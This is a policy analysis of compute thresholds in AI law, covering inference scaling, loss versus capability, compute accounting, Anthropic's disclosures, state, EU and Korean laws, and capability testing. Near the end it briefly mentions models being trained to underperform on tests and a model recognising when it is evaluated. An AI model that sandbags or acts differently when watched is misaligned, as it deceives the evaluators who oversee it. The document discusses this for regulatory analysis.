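The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most detailed measurements of this in 2026. Most tests of AI agents stop after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead tested agents at a range of token budgets and measured how performance changed with budget. The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

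Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25 percent. On a set of difficult mathematical and academic questions, budgets of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22 percent. In AISI's collection of narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the tasks, and some of these required 50 million. One longer exercise simulates an attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens.

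AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the best models on the narrow cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Using twenty times as much computation therefore made the horizon about seven times as long, with no further training.

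This computation is tiny compared with a training run. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters needs roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, about a millionth of V3's pretraining compute. Laws that set thresholds for training compute don't count it, and they could hardly do so, because users decide how much to use after the model is on the market.

Longer runs don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. This gives Heim and Koessler some support, since extra inference compute seems to widen the newest models' lead. However, AISI compared models by age, not training compute, so the result doesn't show that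 the models with the most training compute gain the most.

The results also affect the tests that a compute threshold is supposed to trigger. A developer that tests its model with 2.5 million tokens per task may report that the model can't carry out a long cyberattack, even though a customer who uses more tokens could get it to do so.

### Equal loss, different abilities

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed using them in common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 research on scaling laws, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The numbers below are from 机器之心. The last column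 uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The three Claude models had the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scored over 10 points more than the first. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points less than o3.

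Anthropic competes with OpenAI and was arguing against its proposal, but the index scores can be checked in Epoch AI's public version of the index. There, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, and the three Claude models show the same steady rise.

Loss remains informative when models have had similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator who knew only the loss could tell that GPT-4.5 was a strong model, but not how much reinforcement learning could add to GPT-4o. A regulator who counted only pretraining compute would have the same problem.

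None of this shows that total training compute fails in the same way. Kaplan compares loss with ability and gives no compute figures for the seven models. Suppose two models share a pretraining run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then one gets 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and the other gets 10^25. Their pretraining loss is identical, but their total training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

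Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. If o1's reinforcement learning used just under a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and such training then grew tenfold in the four months before o3, o3's reinforcement learning could have used nearly as much compute as that pretraining run, bringing its total to almost twice GPT-4o's. The same guesses imply that o1 gained about 15 points with an increase in total compute of less than 10 percent. Whether o3 used more or less compute than GPT-4.5 is unknown. GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests a bigger pretraining run, but better data or methods could also have lowered it. Anthropic has given more direct evidence about total compute, stating that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

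### Which computation to count

Counting all of a model's training compute requires rules on what belongs to its training, and modern training methods make those rules hard to write. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the remainder made little difference. Epoch AI identified several kinds of computation that improve the final model but that laws often leave out.

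Teacher models cause the largest discrepancies in counts of training compute. Distillation uses computation to train the teacher, produce its outputs and train the student, and laws typically count only the last. For example, a company might train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into a 3-billion-parameter model for phones, using 2 trillion tokens. The small model's own training takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any threshold for advanced models. If the teacher's training counts too, the total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the phone model falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Counting only the student's training leaves out the source of its ability, but adding the teacher's would treat every distilled model as equal to its teacher, however little it learned.

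DeepSeek's R1 started from the pretrained V3 model, and the chat version of V3 learned from an R1-series model. R1's training also used example answers from V3's training data and comparisons that V3 had helped to make. A rule that added each teacher model's training compute to its student's would therefore count the same pretraining run more than once.

Synthetic data raises similar questions on a smaller scale. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The EU's preamble includes such computation, but Biden's order did not. Models now also filter and grade data, and other models wrote the tools, tasks and marking schemes for the practice environments used to train the Chinese model Kimi K2. Developers also collect some synthetic data by accident. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models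 among the web pages used to pretrain V3, and DeepSeek can't know how much computation went into generating them.

The list also includes reward models, which score answers when simple software can't. DeepSeek avoided them for R1-Zero but used them for R1, to score qualities such as helpfulness. A reward model as large as the model it scores adds roughly 2N operations for every token it processes, a quarter on top of the 8N for generating an answer and training on it.

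Discarded runs are a separate problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of V3 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. There is a good reason to leave failed runs out of a legal count too, since they contribute nothing to the final model's parameters, although what the developer learned from them may have made the final run far more efficient. R1-Zero is an intermediate case, because R1 didn't start from R1-Zero's parameters, but Guo and colleagues describe it as inheriting R1-Zero's reasoning abilities. A law could defensibly include or exclude R1-Zero's training when counting R1's.

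Most of these choices change the total by tens of percent. That matters to a developer just below a threshold, but the uncertainty in any estimate of training compute is about as large. Including the teacher model's own training is the only choice that can change the total by a factor of a hundred or more, so lawmakers should decide first whether to count it.

Even a complete count would give every operation equal weight. Epoch AI thinks a FLOP of reasoning training currently probably adds more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. If that continues, a model could stay well below a threshold and still be much more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch. Regulators can lower the threshold from time to time as pretraining becomes more efficient, but Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough when the training process keeps changing.

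### How well a full count would work

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that R1 came from an unusual period, when developers had used almost no compute on reinforcement learning for reasoning and the first operations therefore brought very large gains. Now that developers use much more compute on it, a total that includes every stage will rise too. A sensible developer would also keep moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning until the last operation in each adds about the same capability. A simple total should then be a fair guide to capability again, at least among developers with similar methods.

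The EU's preamble and California's SB 53 already count reinforcement learning, so neither has the limitation that Kaplan found in pretraining loss. Total training compute is now harder to calculate, because the formula 6ND is no longer enough. A developer has to record how many answers its model wrote during reinforcement learning, how long they were and which other models scored them. It can do this with ordinary logs, which an auditor can check.

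Even with reinforcement learning included at Epoch AI's high estimate, R1's training compute comes to about 40 percent of the European threshold and 4 percent of the American one. R1 would have been covered only under a lower threshold or through a decision based on its abilities, like the designations the EU allows.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer the objection about distillation by arguing that a strong student model needs a strong teacher, which is expensive to train. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators will have had a chance to see the dangerous ability before it reaches smaller models. This argument is strongest when one company trains both models and has to manage the risks of both. It is weaker when an outsider trains the student, because the teacher's safeguards may not carry over. The teacher can also be below every threshold, as R1 was. DeepSeek published R1's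 weights, so anyone with enough hardware can use it to generate training data without asking permission.

Epoch AI doesn't recommend giving up on training compute, and sees much the same practical advantages in it as Heim and Koessler do. It also expects new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models with the most compute, which would make compute useful as a first filter. That filter can't account for inference compute. Regulators can allow for it in the next stage by requiring tests with inference budgets as large as a determined user could afford, but only for models caught by the filter.

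## The Claude models of 2026: leading models below 10^26 and the dispute over a 10^25 line

Some of the best models of 2026 fell below the compute threshold in the American laws. On December 4, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, the best-known opponent of this change, says it would burden companies far from the frontier.

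### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan made the statement in his reply to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss, and McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, repeated it on X. The total was often considerably lower than 10^26, and people outside the company had usually overestimated it. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts post-training, so the figure can be compared with the law's threshold.

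Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he now considers total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's ability than loss. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company may therefore need enormous data centres even if none of its models has a very high operation count.

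Anthropic did not publish training compute totals for individual models. "Most" of a year's releases includes small, cheap models such as Haiku, so the important part of the statement concerns models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan and McCandlish didn't name those models. In the article, Kaplan compares four recent models whose pretrained versions increase in size and strength from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Larger models usually take more compute, so Fable is the most likely of the four to be above 10^26.

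Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who estimates training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, being above 10^26. He thinks the later Opus 4 models, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below it. If he is right, the American threshold covers the best Claude models of December 2026 but not earlier models from that year that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them. SB 53 requires no reports on those earlier models, though the EU's presumption applies to any trained with more than 10^25.

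It is also unclear whether Anthropic's totals include the training of teacher models. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when developers find better architectures, data or training methods. Measuring the improvement requires a common scale for models from different years. Single tests don't provide one for long, because a test that was hard in 2022 is too easy for a 2025 model, and an old model scores zero on the new tests.

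*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a capability scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and that a model scores about 50 percent when the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, which gives comparable numbers even to two models that never took the same test. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

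Next, they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k determines how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta, and got an average k of 0.168. At that value, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

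Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The increase in compute that would have produced the same gain is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. On these figures, better methods supplied slightly more than half of the gain and larger training runs the rest.

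Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated goes further than that. He can see Anthropic's compute figures, which Ho and colleagues could not, and the pace may have changed since their data ended in 2025. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models began to fall much faster in early 2026, so a rate measured on earlier models may be too low for the latest ones.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain even for the period it describes, mainly because k differs so much between the three families:

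| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

When k is low, extra compute seems to help little, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The answer also depends on which models they follow. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives about ninefold a year.

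The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models because a distilled model's own training is only part of the compute behind its abilities. That is sensible for measuring better methods, but the estimate may be too low for a regulator, who needs to know how soon developers can reach a given ability with a low official compute count. Distillation is one of the easiest ways to do that.

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests the opposite. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations each, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest amount of compute, improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times over six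 years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An experiment at 10^19 would miss nearly all of that gain. Ho and colleagues assume that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every size, because they had too little data to test this.

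Davidson's point also makes long extrapolations from the frontier less reliable. A developer who tries to reproduce last year's leading model with a much smaller run benefits less from methods that work best in large runs. So the sixfold rate may hold for a year or two near 10^26 but overstate what a small laboratory can do later.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years. The table uses the central estimate from Ho and colleagues and a slower, threefold rate, which is close to the older rate that DeepMind cited.

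| Time from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The training compute required for this ability drops below 10^25 after about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. At Meta's speed and October 2026 rental prices, the cost of reaching this ability would fall over two years from $285 million to about $8 million at the faster rate, or about $32 million at the slower one, assuming the price of computation stays the same.

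Larger training runs also push more models over the threshold, so an official who only counted covered models would think the law was covering more and more. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. But at threefold gains, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations can do by the end of 2028 what a 10^26 model can do today. The forecasts imply 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, so up to 14 of them would have the ability in question without being covered, although the law covered every model with that ability at the start. At sixfold gains, the law would miss more models.

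The forecasts of how many models will cross 10^26 may also be too high. If other developers have improved their methods as much as Anthropic has, fewer models will cross that threshold, and a larger share of the capable ones will be below it.

This arithmetic assumes that better methods reach every company at about the same time. If they do, a fixed threshold mainly misses models that are behind the frontier. But the Claude models raise the possibility that one company's methods are good enough to put a leading model below the threshold while its rivals' weaker models are above it. R1 and Grok 3 came close to this, since they were about equally capable but on opposite sides of the threshold. It is impossible to tell whether it happened in 2026 without knowing each model's total training compute.

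Kaplan's forecast would hold only if such a lead lasted or other companies also stopped making their training runs larger. If a rival's largest run grows fourfold a year, it will be 16 times as large in two years. A company that stayed at 10^26 would then need methods 16 times as efficient as the rival's to keep up. Anthropic may not stay at 10^26. At the end of November it postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that this run will use around 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The 10^26 threshold would cover that model but still miss its smaller successors.

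### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
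- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would have heavier duties than in California. They would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, bring in an independent evaluator and protect their models against theft. Anthropic describes several ways the government could block or deter dangerous releases, but doesn't choose among them. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and expects that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

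The framework would cover Cedar, the invented company with $5 billion in revenue and an excellent model at 8 × 10^25, as long as enough of the revenue came from AI. Birch, the start-up with a larger but weaker model, would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The state laws give the opposite result for both companies, at least for basic duties. Anthropic's revenue test is also narrower than the states' because it counts only revenue from AI. This spares a small AI laboratory that belongs to a carmaker, but it makes the test harder to apply. A software company that adds AI to an existing product would have to work out how much of that product's revenue comes from AI.

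In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### Sacks's objection

Sacks, previously Trump's AI czar, attacked the draft the next day. In his post on 24/7 Wall St., he said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. He also put leading models at roughly 10^27, about a hundred times the proposed 10^25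 threshold.

The framework's text contradicts most of the first claim. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties, however much compute its model used, and neither would an independent developer who fine-tunes a published model. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that used 10^25 with no financial threshold, but Cimino's description suggests that the draft follows the framework.

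Sacks's claim that the bill would "eventually" cover far more companies is harder to dismiss. The $500 million limit rises only with inflation, while AI revenue is growing across the software industry. A company with that much revenue can already afford a training run of 10^25 operations, and in a few years nearly every large software company that trains its own models may meet the compute condition. A firm with $600 million in AI revenue and an unremarkable model would then need an outside evaluator and two risk reports a year. This is a real cost, but the firm would not be small, and "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration.

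The framework also leaves unclear whether fine-tuning someone else's model counts as developing a model. Suppose a large software firm lightly fine-tunes a published model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. On a broad reading, the firm is now the developer of a model above the threshold. A rule like the European Commission's one-third test for modifications would settle most such cases and remove one of the better reasons for companies that don't build frontier models to worry.

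The second claim is wrong for many important models. If a frontier model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a 10^25 threshold is less than ten times lower, not a hundred times lower. Sacks may be right about the largest runs at other companies, and Anthropic didn't release its information until four days after he spoke. But the size of the largest run doesn't show where the threshold should be, because a law that aims to cover every leading model needs a threshold below the least compute used to train any of them.

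A 10^25 line would also cover many models that aren't leading. Since the money test excludes small developers, the extra coverage seems justified for a duty to test and report. The lower line won't solve the problem for long, because the ability that takes 10^26 training operations today may take fewer than 10^25 by early 2028.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Anthropic is large enough to absorb compliance costs more easily than a smaller competitor just above the limits, but the threshold it wants would also cover several of its own models that state laws now exempt. Its critics see self-interest elsewhere in the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).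 Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that this could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Covering more models would achieve little if the duties were too weak. Anthropic has since promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Sacks is a technology investor, so he could benefit from lighter rules for young companies. He also prefers product liability to an approval regime as a way to discipline AI developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. That view gives him reason to oppose the bill whatever threshold it sets.

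### What outsiders can check

The public learned that these models were below 10^26 only because Anthropic chose to reveal it. Nesov's estimates for the Opus 4 models show why outsiders got it wrong. He started from the cost of running a model and the profit Anthropic probably makes on it, which suggest how many parameters are active for each token. He then assumed a ratio of training tokens to active parameters. After the disclosure, he revised both numbers. The standard formula, 6ND, gives the totals in the last row:

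| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The number of parameters enters this calculation twice, because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Reducing it by about 30 percent therefore halves the total, and the lower token ratio halves it again. Both guesses were reasonable given what Nesov knew, but they put the model on opposite sides of the American threshold. Public counts of models above 10^26 depend partly on estimates like these.

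California's officials don't have much more information, since SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to include training compute. The European Commission should know more from the notifications it receives.

Heim and Koessler suggested that cloud providers could help check a model's training compute, but for a company like Anthropic, the providers' records give only an upper limit. The same chips may run experiments, generate synthetic data, train several models and answer customers' questions. The provider can't tell how much of the total went into one model, so an inspector would need the company's own training logs.

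Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators a level of access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could confirm that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing exactly how much compute it used.

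An earlier assessment shows what the public must take on trust under this arrangement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose where its findings depended on redacted material. Secrecy is less of a problem for training compute, because two competent auditors with the same logs and counting rules should reach nearly the same total, while much of METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations.

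### Agreements that rely on watching large clusters

Some proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would make all improvements in algorithms public. According to backslashN, the plan's designers consider this safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster that could use the improvements. The disclosure suggests that smaller clusters may become dangerous sooner than the designers expected.

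For example, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed Meta achieved, so inspectors could safely ignore it. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, it could train an equally capable model in 81 days, or in about ten and a half months if the gains were threefold. Such a cluster has about a fiftieth of the capacity at which Biden's order required owners to report. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, and there are many more of those. Another commenter in the thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

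Nesov is less pessimistic because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods of 2026 give a threefold saving, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, which the hidden cluster would need eight years to perform. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and the most dangerous may be among those it leaves out.

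A small cluster is also much more useful for copying a method than for discovering one. If Kaplan is right that research needs huge amounts of compute, inspectors who watch the largest sites can still slow the search for better methods. Once a method is public or stolen, they have little control over who uses it. Plan A's requirement to publish every improvement would give covert projects the methods they couldn't easily discover themselves. Keeping the methods secret would give inspectors more time, but each country would then have to trust that the others weren't pulling ahead.

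## How the laws differ, and what could replace or supplement compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations can trigger a reporting requirement, define a term, or be one condition among several. Two laws with the same threshold may therefore treat the same model very differently.

### The laws side by side

The table compares the 2023 US executive order with the laws in force or about to take effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

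| Law | Number and its role | Computation counted | Money test | Who can change the number | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models; triggers reports | Training, with no further detail | None | Secretary of Commerce | Reports on training plans, security and test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25; a presumption the developer can rebut | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data | None | European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | Notification within two weeks, then testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
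| California, SB 53 | 10^26; part of the definition of a frontier model | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Basic report and incident reports; for large developers, also a safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | As in California | Legislature | Much as in California, plus disclosure statements and fees |
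| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California | As in California | Legislature | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26; one of three conditions | All computation used in training | None for the safety duties | Government, by amending a decree | Risk assessment and reduction, a system for handling incidents, and reports to the science ministry |

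The EU and South Korea let officials change the compute threshold without a new act of parliament, and so did the executive order. In the American states, only legislators can change it. State thresholds are therefore more likely to go out of date, but companies can rely on them for longer.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on companies whose AI systems took more computation to train than a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

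In South Korea, the safety duties in Article 32 apply only if a system is above the compute threshold, advanced and risky. In the EU, by contrast, a developer above the threshold has the extra duties until it persuades officials that its model is not among the most advanced. South Korea's approach protects harmless large models better than any other law in the table, but it also gives developers more room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, because whether a system is advanced or risky is a matter of judgement.

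When the act took effect, the science ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the test. By outside estimates, Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier, so either the ministry did not accept those estimates or it thought the model failed another condition. The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Revenue matters only for a separate rule that requires foreign companies above certain levels of revenue or use to appoint a representative in the country.

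### Three models

Suppose three developers each offer a general-purpose language model in all of these places. The costs below again use Meta's speed and the October 2026 rent.

| | 3 × 10^24 operations | 4 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate training cost | $9 million | $114 million | $570 million |
| US executive order, if still in force | Not covered | Not covered | Developer must report |
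| EU AI Act | Ordinary duties; extra ones only if the model is among the most advanced or the Commission designates it | Extra duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Extra duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Covered; revenue determines the duties |
| South Korea's safety duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the model meets the other two conditions |

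The smallest model took slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3. Leaving it out is right if it is mediocre, but if it is as good as R1 was in January 2025, only the EU's law, of those in the table, could impose safety duties. The Commission would probably have to find the model without a notification from its developer.

The middle model's legal treatment depends mostly on where the developer sells it. The EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, while the other laws don't cover it. It might be as unremarkable as Llama 3.1 405B is today, or one of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. California's proposed AB 1 would cover it in either case, and so would Anthropic's framework if the developer were rich enough.

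For the largest model, whether the developer has basic or full duties in the three states depends on its revenue, as it did for Alder and Birch. How the developer built the model can also matter. If a company took a published model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations and added 4 × 10^25 of its own, it would not be a frontier developer in California, because its own share is below 10^26. It also would not normally become the provider of a new model in the EU, because it added only a quarter of the original compute.

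### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball had argued against compute thresholds for some time before proposing an alternative. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that two groups could weaken thresholds. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies have little compute and good reason to use it more efficiently, and large companies may use less of it to avoid scrutiny.

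In 2025, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a replacement in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate mainly the company, instead of the individual model or its uses. The rules would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development passed a large amount, such as $1 billion. Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and any such test would cover that company.

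The best argument for this approach is that much of what makes a developer dangerous or safe applies to all its models. A company has one security system protecting them and one set of rules for what agents may do on its computers. The breach of Hugging Face involved two models and hundreds of agents in an internal test. A rule about the company could cover that test without anyone deciding which model caused the damage or how many operations it took to train. The rule would also cover a small model that a rich laboratory distilled from a large one.

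A spending test can also miss dangerous models. At $285 million for 10^26 operations, a company with a $900 million research budget could train a model above every threshold in the table for about a third of that budget, and a $1 billion test would exempt it. As training gets more efficient, the test would still cover the leading companies but would miss many of the developers who could by then reproduce what those companies can do now.

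Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most serious risks for now come from a few companies with very large budgets, and that lawmakers can add narrower rules for particular models or uses. This is convincing for new dangers, which usually appear first at a leading laboratory, but less so for dangers that spread. The narrower rules would still need a way to pick out models, which is the problem compute thresholds were meant to solve.

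Legislation already uses parts of this idea. The state laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the main duties, and SB 27 uses research spending. Both approaches still require a model above a compute threshold, so they narrow the compute test, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to replace it.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Lawmakers could also regulate models based on what they can do. A law could apply, for example, to any model that gives a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, or that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. Testers would give the model realistic tasks and compare its results with those of people working without it. The law would apply if the difference exceeded some limit.

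Testing models for dangerous abilities would correctly classify the models that a compute threshold misclassifies. A harmless model would pass even if it was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a dangerous one would fail even if it was trained with only 3 × 10^24. The law would not go out of date as training became more efficient, because an ability is equally dangerous no matter how little compute a developer needs to produce it.

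If a law applies to models based on tests of their abilities, nobody knows whether it covers a model until someone has run the tests. If every developer has to run them, a university group with a small model has to pay for the same testing as a large laboratory. If only some developers have to, the law needs another rule to say which ones, and the ability test is no longer the trigger.

Computation is a small part of the cost. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, testers run each one 10 times, and every run may use 50 million tokens, the largest budget that AISI needed on its narrow cybersecurity tasks. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, the total is

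2 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10 × 5 × 10^7) ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP

or about $10,000 at the training prices used above. It would still be only about $100,000 if the chips ran ten times less efficiently than in training. Most of the expense is in writing good tasks, hiring experts in biology and security, and running trials with human volunteers. Few small developers have those people.

Tests can also mismeasure a model's abilities. A low token budget hides abilities, and a developer can train its model to do badly on a particular test. The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. 机器之心 reports that, of the four recent Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being evaluated.

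Kaplan argues that a capability measure is hard to game if it uses a broad index of useful abilities. To make its model look weak, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a good chance of catching a lie. This argument works for general ability, which customers pay for, but much less well for knowledge of dangerous viruses, which a company could hide without losing many customers.

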